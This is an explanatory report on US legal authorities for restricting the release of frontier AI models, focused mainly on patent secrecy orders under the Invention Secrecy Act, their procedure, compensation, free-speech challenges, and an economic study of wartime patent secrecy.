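# US legal powers to restrict the release of dangerous AI models, and their precedents

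## What it means to restrict the release of an AI model

The United States has no general statute on who may use a powerful AI model, but older laws let the federal government keep inventions, weapons data, software and goods away from people who might misuse them. Congress wrote most of these laws with other things in mind, such as wartime patents, the atomic bomb and industrial production for the Korean War, and officials are now trying to apply them to AI. The government first used one directly against a frontier model in June 2026, when it issued an export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

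A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training produces a file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model turns a user's input into output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, which causes much of the difficulty in restricting a model.

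### Forms of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of openness for AI models, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, training data and code anyone may download, change and share. Four forms of release matter most for legal purposes, and they differ mainly in whether the developer can undo the release.

Publishing the weights is the most open of the four. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, run it on their own machine, and retrain it, including to remove its refusals to help with harmful requests. Nobody can undo this kind of release. Sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a fix. As the *Frontier Open-Weight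 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, it then falls to the hosting sites and the businesses that run the model for others to check who uses it and how.

Most commercial models reach the public through API access, where the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that this lets the provider update its safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement "structured access", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Access is reversible, but cutting off a customer does not recall the answers that customer already has. A competitor can use a collection of such answers to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation.

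A developer can also keep the same set-up but limit access to approved partners. This kind of release is the easiest to reverse, because the developer knows who every user is. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the Trump administration, and quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

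The fourth form, publishing the research behind a model, is easy to overlook because no model changes hands. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described a cautious release as starting with papers and the general architecture, then an API, and finally the weights. On that view, publishing research is the mildest step, but it is permanent, because readers cannot unlearn a training method. It also helps them build the next model, not just understand the last one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government might constrain dangerous AI, treats research separately from models. It compares computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

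Weights can also get out without anyone deciding to release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers and that some of the fixes would take years. A rule that keeps a model closed therefore depends on the developer's security.

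### Why a model can count as dangerous

US policy currently focuses on cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. Reports of malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks became more frequent and more detailed during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses both uses. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of cyber capability, and the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch vulnerabilities. The main argument for releasing a model to approved partners some weeks before the public is that defenders can patch some vulnerabilities before everyone else has the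 model.

The worry about biological weapons concerns novices more than experts, because a model might supply practical know-how and troubleshooting that otherwise take years of training to acquire. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. That is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help, and the evidence on real-world harm is still limited.

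Open-weight models also have this ability. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. Some analysts therefore judge a release by its *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already get. However, a long series of releases that each add a little danger can together add a lot.

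### What a law can act on

A government can try to keep a dangerous capability from spreading by controlling knowledge at its source, restricting transfers to foreigners, or regulating a company's conduct.

Two US powers restrict information at its source. A Patent Office secrecy order forbids an inventor from disclosing the invention described in a patent application, and blocks the patent. The Atomic Energy Act goes further and controls information about nuclear weapons, which it calls "Restricted Data", from the moment the information exists.

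Export law restricts transfers. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a State Department licence to export weapons and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, do the same for items with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". BIS can also immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency.

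The remaining tools apply to companies. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. Procurement law lets the government set conditions for its suppliers. The government can also review a model before release if the developer agrees. Because this review is voluntary, it is hardly a legal power, though it can restrict access as effectively as one.

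The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the training and distribution of frontier models. For partial measures, it ranks the Defense Production Act, the Export Administration Regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the more promising authorities, and the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising.

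### Prior restraint

Any of these powers may conflict with the First Amendment if it is used to stop speech. A *prior restraint* is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens, and US courts presume it invalid, mostly for practical reasons. When the state punishes someone for publishing, that person gets a trial first, and the public can read the words and judge the punishment. A ban in advance rests on an official's prediction of harm, which outsiders cannot check because they have not seen the words. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the ban. Mark and Scher distinguish a *classic* prior restraint, which survives only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, from an *administrative*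 one, a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant, which courts accept more readily. They put classifying AI research in the first group, and requiring government approval for weight releases and API access in the second. All of this applies only if speech is at stake, and the courts have not settled how far code counts as speech, let alone model weights.

### Whether Congress has licensed frontier models

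As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law requiring licenses for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) lists three serious bills, each of which would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced in a press release on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, is still a discussion draft, and most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

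People use the word "license" loosely in this debate. Under the July version of the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the outside organisations that check developers' work, while developers would publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none had reached the floor by mid-September. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

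The president cannot make up for the lack of a statute by issuing an executive order. Executive Order 14409 offers developers a voluntary framework in which the government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. A writer at Just Security argued that this conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully have gone further without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion using the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic and political importance.

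The order may work differently in practice. Within weeks of its signing, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime, citing the public's loss of access to Fable and the narrow release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion in August. By then the administration had reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it, and it was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

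Further steps have also been agreements. Six companies signed a White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that refuses an agreement has broken no licensing law, which would matter a good deal in court, although the critics have a fair point about the pressure on companies to agree.

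### Questions for comparing the powers

Five questions make powers as different as patent secrecy and the DPA comparable.

A power to restrict release can have large gaps in what it covers. Patent secrecy does not apply to an inventor who never seeks a patent. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the EAR generally do not apply to software that its maker has already published without restrictions, which is a problem when the government's concern is publication itself.

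An official who first hears of an open-weight model from the press may have no time to restrict its release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares the dates on which developers announced models with the dates on which they published the weights. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, while Moonshot took eleven days to publish Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July 2026. Developers published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced the models. A power that depends on months of rulemaking is useless against a release that fast, though it may help with later ones.

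*Leakage* means restricted knowledge reaching the people it was kept from, whether by disclosure, copying or independent reinvention. Reinvention is a particular concern with AI because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. An order against a single model may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by months rather than decades. The delay would vary between users, because running a large model takes memory, chips and engineers as well as the weights. A small hospital may lack these resources, while a national laboratory could put the model to work quickly.

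A court may be able to review an order restricting a model's release before it takes effect, only afterwards, or hardly at all. Secret evidence makes any challenge harder. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, and the tests used to decide which models it covers are classified.

Restrictions on release can deprive inventors of income and companies of customers. With open-weight models, much of the loss would fall on third parties, such as researchers who test models for flaws or developers who adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. In June 2026, when the restrictions were a few weeks old, RANE forecast that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and shift sales to Chinese competitors.

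## Patent secrecy orders: procedure, compensation and court challenges

A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so a published patent on a weapon could help foreign militaries build it. Congress first passed a law to address this problem in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War, and passed another in July 1940. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described both laws as covering only wartime secrecy.

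After the Second World War the Patent Office rescinded 6,575 secrecy orders, according to the Wikipedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, but by 1951 the number in force had risen to nearly 2,400. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article on private inventors, that the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan and that the return of peace would have released the secret inventions automatically. The Department of Defense sent Congress a draft bill to keep the power in peacetime. The department told the Speaker of the House that it could not estimate the cost because nobody could know how many inventions the orders would cover. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is now sections 181 to 188 of Title 35 of the US Code.

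### What happens to an application

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) checks every patent application for security risks before ordinary examination, so it would check a radar-absorbing paint submitted by an engineer with no government ties. In an October 2025 court motion, the examiners' union described this check as a side duty for 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership While Lawsuit* (2025). The union said those 25 spend little more than two minutes on each application. It was fighting an executive order that excluded it on national security grounds, so it had a reason to make the work sound minor. Its figure of about 50 secrecy orders a year is below the official count for each of fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

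The screener compares the paint with the Patent Security Category Review List, which the defence agencies supply and the government keeps classified. Outsiders have seen two editions. The 1971 list includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government released the 2009 list with almost everything blacked out except broad headings such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply". Nestor found that these headings match the 1971 ones exactly. The engineer therefore cannot check in advance whether radar paint is on the current list.

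If the screener thinks that disclosure *might* harm national security, the Patent Office shows the application to the defence agencies. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board coordinates the review within the Department of Defense. If an agency decides that disclosure *would be* "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The statute, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, does not define that phrase. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency only needs to think that disclosure *might* be harmful.

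*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1981), the published record of a subcommittee's 1980 hearings, gives figures for fiscal 1979. The Patent Office received 107,409 applications that year and referred 4,829, about one in 22, to the defence agencies. It issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already had classification markings when they arrived. An assistant commissioner testified that the office's role in issuing an order was "basically ministerial". Even so, agencies withdrew 15 orders that year because of information the office gave them, without the applicants having to ask. The office would tell an agency, for example, if the supposedly secret information was already in print.

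Once the order arrives, the engineer cannot describe the paint to anyone who did not already know about it. The order covers the invention, not just the application, so a journal article or a sales pitch would also break it. It also covers anyone else's application that contains a significant part of the same material. According to the USPTO's manual, *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the engineer must warn any US citizen in the United States who has heard about the paint. If a foreign national has heard about it, the engineer must tell the office and must not tell that person about the order.

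Even before a secrecy order exists, an inventor needs a licence to apply for a patent abroad during the six months after filing in the United States, which gives the agencies time to review the application. Once an order is in force, the agency that requested it must also agree to the licence.

Wilfully disclosing an invention under a secrecy order can bring a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the inventor loses the patent and any claim for compensation.

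An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely by finding that the national interest still requires it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, the order continues until some months after the war or emergency ends.

The engineer can petition the Patent Office to rescind the order. The office forwards the petition to the defence agency that wanted the order, and that agency decides whether to keep it. If the agency refuses to rescind it, the engineer has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Patent Office. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive five petitions for rescission a year and 20 for permission to disclose an invention or modify an order. The office does not accept these petitions electronically, and it keeps the files in a locked vault, according to its supporting statement *Secrecy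 and License to Export* (2026).

### The three types of order

The burden of a secrecy order depends a good deal on its type. A Type I order covers unclassified technology that export law already controls. It withholds the patent, but the owner can still make and sell the product in the United States, sell it abroad with an export licence, and apply for patents in certain allied countries. USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) describes complying with such an order as essentially the same as following export rules.

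Type II orders cover information that is or could be classified and whose owner has a security agreement with the Department of Defense. The owner handles the application like any other classified document.

Type III covers everything else, including classifiable information whose owner has no security agreement. It forbids disclosing the invention to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although the office often attaches a permit that relaxes this. The engineer with the radar paint would probably get Type III if the agency considered the formula classifiable, and Type I if it were only concerned about exports.

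### How many orders there are

The Patent Office counts its secrecy orders each year, and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, has obtained the figures under the Freedom of Information Act and published them. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Orders on private inventions in which the government has no property interest are called "John Doe" orders. The figures below for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 come from the group's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

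| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (second-hand) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 row is less reliable because its figures come from a video and an unsigned web page. The patent attorney Steve Hansen gave the total and the John Doe figure in the video, *Your patent sucks* (2026). The web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, has all four numbers. They fit the official total for 2024, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

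New orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113. The official figures include no reason for the increase, but Type II orders for US-owned inventions rose from 8 to 94, which suggests more classified contract work rather than a push to restrict private inventors.

The count of zero John Doe orders in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the 102 Type III orders that the Department of Defense requested that year. The 1991 account describes Type III as the order for sensitive inventions with no known government property interest. Either the office now uses Type III more widely, or it counts private inventors in some way that the table does not explain, so the John Doe column is a rough guide at best.

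Lifting a secrecy order does not necessarily lead to a patent. Agencies lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018, but when the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the Patent Office had no record that any had.

### Getting paid

During the Second World War, an inventor under a secrecy order had to offer the invention to the government to preserve a claim for compensation. A wartime letter from the U.S. Patent Office advised one inventor to do so "promptly". Even then, the 1940 law let the inventor sue only after receiving the patent, which could not happen until the order ended. Section 183 of the U.S. Code now offers two routes to compensation.

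The engineer with the radar paint can file an administrative claim with the agency that requested the order, say the Navy, as soon as the Patent Office gives notice that it would otherwise grant the patent. The claim can cover both the damage from secrecy and any government use of the paint. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the Navy can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. If it values the claim at $400,000 and the engineer wants $2 million, the Navy can pay at most $300,000, and the engineer can sue for more in the Court of Federal Claims or the local federal district court.

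The engineer's other option is to wait without ever applying to the Navy. If the order ends, the engineer can take the patent straight to the Court of Federal Claims. This avoids arguing about a secret invention in court, but the wait could last decades.

The law does not specify whether an inventor on the administrative route can sue while the order is still in force, which was the issue in *Halpern*. In 1941 Otto Halpern worked out a way to hide objects from radar, and he developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory. He applied for a patent in March 1945 and received a secrecy order in May. In 1951 the Patent Office told him that it would allow fourteen of his claims if not for the order. The military departments refused to pay him, and he sued in 1956. The government argued that he had to wait until the order ended, and that a trial would expose state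 secrets in any case.

In 1958 the Second Circuit ruled that Halpern could sue at once. The trial judge could close the trial to the public if doing so carried no serious risk of revealing military secrets. The court also limited the state secrets privilege, which normally lets the government withhold evidence, because applying it in full would have made the rights Congress created "completely illusory". The ruling favored Halpern, but it gave him only the right to a trial after thirteen years of secrecy.

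Eugene Clift, a later inventor, had trouble proving his claim even after secrecy ended. He had patented a cipher system and sought compensation, including for the government's use of it. To prove that use, he needed documents about the government's own cipher systems. In *Clift v. United States* (1979), the Second Circuit upheld the refusal to hand them over on state secrets grounds, but revived his case so that he could try to prove it without them.

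Damage from a secrecy order is hard to prove. As Hansen points out, compensation cannot be speculative, and an inventor who was never allowed to bring a product to market has no sales to show. By 1980 a House committee report had concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". According to the report, private inventors had to choose between publishing without protection and applying for a patent and risking confiscation.

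### Free speech challenges

Two orders in 1978 briefly brought patent secrecy to public attention. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data. In Seattle, Carl Nicolai and three colleagues had applied for one on a voice scrambler for ordinary telephones and citizens' band radios. Both applications received secrecy orders that April at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Davida's university protested publicly, and the agency withdrew his order in June. Nicolai's group went to the press and to members of Congress, and got theirs lifted in October. The disputes helped push the NSA and academics towards voluntary review of cryptography papers.

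No court ruled on either order, so whether they violated the First Amendment was never decided. The argument that they did is that a secrecy order is a prior restraint, and that a John Doe order restricts speech about the inventor's own work rather than a government secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no court challenge of this kind.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force requested a secrecy order on it. The inventors sued in May 2014 for compensation and argued that the order violated their right to free speech. The order was no longer in effect when the court ruled in September 2015, and the judge held that a past restriction did not give them standing to seek a declaration that it was unconstitutional. They settled the compensation claim for $63,000 that December, according to the Federation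 of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

Nestor calls the inventor's position a Catch-22. Inventors who obey a secrecy order and wait for it to end lose the chance to challenge it. Suing while the order is in force is difficult because the case involves secret material and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. *Halpern* may not help inventors bring free speech claims, because the court there relied on a right to compensation that Congress had created, and Congress has created no similar procedure for those claims.

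Suing before an order is issued is hardly easier, because the plaintiff has to show that the order is imminent. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), an inventor asked for a secrecy order on a cheap method of enriching uranium, which he said could be used to make nuclear bombs. The Departments of Defense and Energy declined. Since even that request failed, it is hard to see how another inventor could prove that an order is imminent.

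Nestor found only two relevant cases under the Act that raised the First Amendment, and in one of them the inventor could not identify any order. Other cases may remain under seal. Nestor proposes letting inventors keep their standing after an order ends, so that an agency could not avoid a ruling by lifting the order.

### Publishing instead of patenting

In 1979, the NSA's director admitted the Invention Secrecy Act's biggest weakness, saying that if an inventor had chosen to publish in an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

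Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which took full effect in 2013, made this weakness worse. Patents now go to the first inventor to file rather than the first to invent. An inventor can still publish first and file within a year. Doing so has the new advantage that if a rival independently publishes the same idea between the inventor's publication and filing, the rival's publication does not count against the application. Inventors therefore have a reason to publish early, and a secrecy order would be pointless if the invention were already public.

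This seems right, but Nestor gives no figures on how often inventors publish first. Inventors who also want patents in China or parts of Europe have good reason not to publish first, because the rules there are much stricter. Nestor's other claim, that the reform made inventors more comfortable selling abroad before they file, looks backwards. Under the old law, only sales and public use inside the United States counted against a patent. The 2013 law made foreign sales count too, unless the inventor files within a year.

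Nestor would remove the grace period for sensitive inventions, but only if the government first told inventors which technologies it considers sensitive. The British patent office released its list of these technologies in 2008 with few redactions, which makes the secrecy of the American list harder to defend.

### Whether the power could reach AI

Nothing in the Act excludes AI. If a company applied for a patent on a training method that made models much better at breaking into computers, an agency could request a secrecy order. If the order were issued, the company could not describe the method in a paper or at a conference.

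The order might also stop the company from releasing a model, depending on what the application describes. Publishing weights along with the code to run them reveals a model's architecture, so an order on a new architecture would probably prevent an open-weight release. An order on a training method might not, because weights reveal little about how the developer produced them. API access reveals even less than published weights do.

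The larger problem is that the Patent Office cannot screen methods that a lab keeps as trade secrets. Even a lab that does file could publish the model the same day, because the Act punishes only people who disclose an invention knowing that an order covers it. Reviews are also slow compared with AI releases. Under the office's rules, an application under security review stays unpublished for at least six months after filing, while some developers publish weights within days of announcing a model. Secrecy orders would constrain a Chinese developer even less, since under the rules the office does not send the defence agencies applications for inventions made outside the United States.

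The public record does not show whether any current order covers an AI invention. The annual counts sort orders by agency and type, not by technology, and the criteria are secret. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, while the NSA requested two. If some of these cover AI, a reasonable guess is that they concern military uses such as targeting or signal processing rather than general-purpose models.

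The executive branch could apply secrecy orders to AI without asking Congress. Defence agencies could add AI methods to the classified list, if they have not already done so. The president can also decide which agencies may request orders, and used that authority in 2003 to add the Department of Homeland Security. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comment on withholding patents to protect economic security, though the Act still refers only to national security. Secrecy orders would not reach a lab that never files a patent application. A lab that develops a model under a defence contract is more exposed, because the government may have a property interest in the invention. If it does, an order requires only that disclosure "might be detrimental" to national security.

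## What wartime patent secrecy concealed and what it cost

Economists rarely get to study secret inventions, but they can study those of the Second World War because the Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, lifted most of the orders on a single day, and left records in government archives. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses those records to work out what the orders hid and how they affected the firms that received them.

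### The wartime programme

Under the 1940 law, patent examiners forwarded any application that seemed to bear on national defence to a special War Division, where reviewers from four agencies could read it. A recommendation from one agency was enough for a secrecy order. Lifting an order early required all four to agree, which took two to six months. A 1945 letter describes a "natural tendency" to be cautious and leave orders in place. Inventors had no right of appeal until the 1951 Act.

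By 14 June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed. Between 2005 and 2015, it issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. The wartime orders were concentrated in a few fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45% of those in cryptography and 38% of those in radar had been secret. In the peak year for each field, the share was well over half.

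On 30 August 1945 the new Commissioner of Patents, Casper Ooms, signed an order rescinding all outstanding secrecy orders, effective 30 November. The delay gave the agencies time to list exceptions. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear inventions.

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, in the records of three wartime agencies. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979, and the rest were abandoned or still secret. The records also list about 19,000 applications that reviewers considered but did not restrict. These make a useful comparison group because an examiner had thought they might be sensitive. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret long after 1945. Since about a quarter of the orders are missing, some secret patents are probably in the comparison groups, which would make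 any effect of secrecy look smaller than it was.

### Firms that left the affected fields

The obvious way to measure the effect on a firm is to compare its patenting before and after its first secrecy order. This doesn't work, because a firm can only receive an order when it is busy filing applications. Gross instead compared firms' patenting before the war with their patenting after it, and asked whether the change depended on how many of their wartime applications became secret:

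$$Y_{it} = \sum_t \beta_t \,(\text{SecrecyRate}_i \times \text{Period}_t) + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is 1 if firm $i$ filed at least one patent in a given technology field during period $t$, and 0 otherwise. $\text{SecrecyRate}_i$ is the share of the firm's 1940–45 applications in that field that received secrecy orders. The term $\alpha_i$ captures permanent differences between firms, $\delta_t$ captures changes that affect all firms in a period, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term. The periods are five-year blocks from 1930 to 1960, excluding the war. So $\beta_t$ is the change since 1930–34 in the chance of patenting for a firm whose wartime applications all received orders, relative to the change for a firm with almost none. The main sample includes only firms that had patented in the field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in it.

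The table gives the estimates in percentage points.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| No wartime research contract | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| Wartime research contract | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | −21.7 | −18.1 | −17.9 |

A firm with half its applications secret was therefore about 13 points less likely to patent in the field just after the war than a firm with almost none. The estimates for contractors and for large firms are not statistically distinguishable from zero. A contractor with a secret invention still had the government as a customer, but a small firm without a contract might have had nobody to sell to. The drops were similar, at 27, 36 and 21 points, when Gross looked at whether firms patented in any field.

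One weakness of these estimates is that a high secrecy rate can simply mean that a firm filed very little. A firm whose only wartime application was made secret has a rate of 100%. The $\alpha_i$ term accounts for firms that were always small, but not for firms whose research was already winding down during the war. It is reassuring that heavily and lightly affected firms showed no significant difference in trend overall before the war. Among firms that had patented in only one field, however, Gross's supplementary estimates show a large and significant difference in trend by 1935–39, before any orders existed. The large post-war drops for that group (61 to 85 points) are therefore weak evidence about the effect of secrecy.

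It is also unclear whether the firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Officials at the August 1945 meeting that ended the programme worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to keep their work secret. Gross leans towards the view that firms did cut research, based on the sensible but indirect argument that small firms reacted most even though large firms find it easier to switch to trade secrets.

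### Products missing from Du Pont's catalogue

Secrecy could also keep a finished product off the market. Gross tested this by searching five editions of the catalogue of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 word stems. A stem is the root that related words share, so singular and plural count together. The stems referred to chemical compounds and processes, and all first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945, 45 of them in a secret patent.

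| Catalogue | Found, of 45 stems from secret patents | Found, of 527 other stems |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 (4%) | 40 (8%) |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 (9%) |
| 1946 | 1 (2%) | 59 (11%) |
| 1949 | 3 (7%) | 61 (12%) |
| 1955–56 | 6 (13%) | 81 (15%) |

The gaps in 1944 and 1946 are statistically significant and the others are not, which fits a temporary ban on sales. But the counts are very small. If the secret stems had appeared at the same rate as the rest, Gross would have found about four of them in 1944 and five in 1946, so the result depends on four missing stems in each edition. The effect on stems also weakened when Gross allowed for one-letter scanning errors, although the effect on whole words remained. Customers may also have bought a substitute from someone else, in which case Du Pont or its suppliers lost money with little harm to the public.

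### Inventions that built on secret patents

A patent lists earlier patents on closely related inventions. In the 1940s examiners added most of these citations, so a citation shows that two inventions are related, but not that the later inventor had read about the earlier invention. Economists count the citations a patent receives as a rough measure of how much it contributed to later inventions.

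Secret patents received more citations than other patents from the same class and filing year. Gross puts the difference at 2.6, on a mean of 4.6, though the coefficients in the table add up to 2.5. This simple comparison cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of selection, because reviewers picked out the important inventions, which would have attracted attention anyway.

Because the secrecy orders shared an end date, 30 November 1945, inventions filed earlier in the war could be secret for longer. A radio invention filed in autumn 1940 could be secret for five years, but one filed in spring 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each year's secret patents with non-secret patents from the same class and year, then looked at how the difference changed over the war. Reviewers favoured important inventions in every year, so that bias should cancel out, leaving the effect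 of a longer or shorter period of secrecy.

This only works if reviewers applied the same standard throughout. Gross found no sign in the agencies' records that the standard changed. The share of reviewed applications that became secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, which, if anything, suggests a looser standard for secrecy later. That would have hidden the effect Gross was looking for rather than created it.

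The secrecy orders delayed patents for less time than the orders could have lasted. Secret applications from 1940 took about 2.5 years longer to become patents than similar applications that were not secret. Those from 1943 took 0.8 years longer, and those from 1944 and 1945 took no measurable extra time.

Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents ever to be cited, in a group where 86% of patents were cited at least once. For patents from 1945, this gap had reversed, a swing of 12.9 points. The 1945 secret patents also received about 1.7 times as many citations as those from 1940. Firms' citations to their own earlier patents showed no such pattern, as one would expect, since a secrecy order doesn't stop a firm from knowing about its own invention.

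Most of the loss came in the first few years after filing. Three years after filing, the 1945 secret patents were 22.7 percentage points more likely than the 1940 ones to be cited by a new application, again relative to comparable patents. The difference was 18.6 points after four years and no longer distinguishable from zero after five. Gross interprets this as a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of the original ideas.

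Secrecy orders on contractors' patents had no detectable effect on later invention, possibly because contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with reliable suppliers. Contractors held 60 to 80% of the secret patents, so the measurable loss comes from the minority of orders issued to everyone else, which limits the finding considerably.

Secrecy did no visible harm to whole fields either. The patent classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, apart from a dip in 1946–48 that may just reflect demobilisation. Gross has no clean comparison group, though, so a moderate loss across a whole field could have gone unnoticed.

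### Whether the secrets stayed secret

To test whether the orders worked, Gross traced 1,143 word stems that were new to patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of which came from secret patents. The words from secret patents did not spread through other patents or books while the orders were in force, which suggests that the orders worked. Their use followed the same trend as that of words from other patents until 1945, then jumped and stayed higher until at least 1955. In Google's collection of scanned books, the jump was about 0.4 uses per million words, compared with an average of 0.2 for all the words in the sample. Words from applications that reviewers had considered but left public showed no jump in the books.

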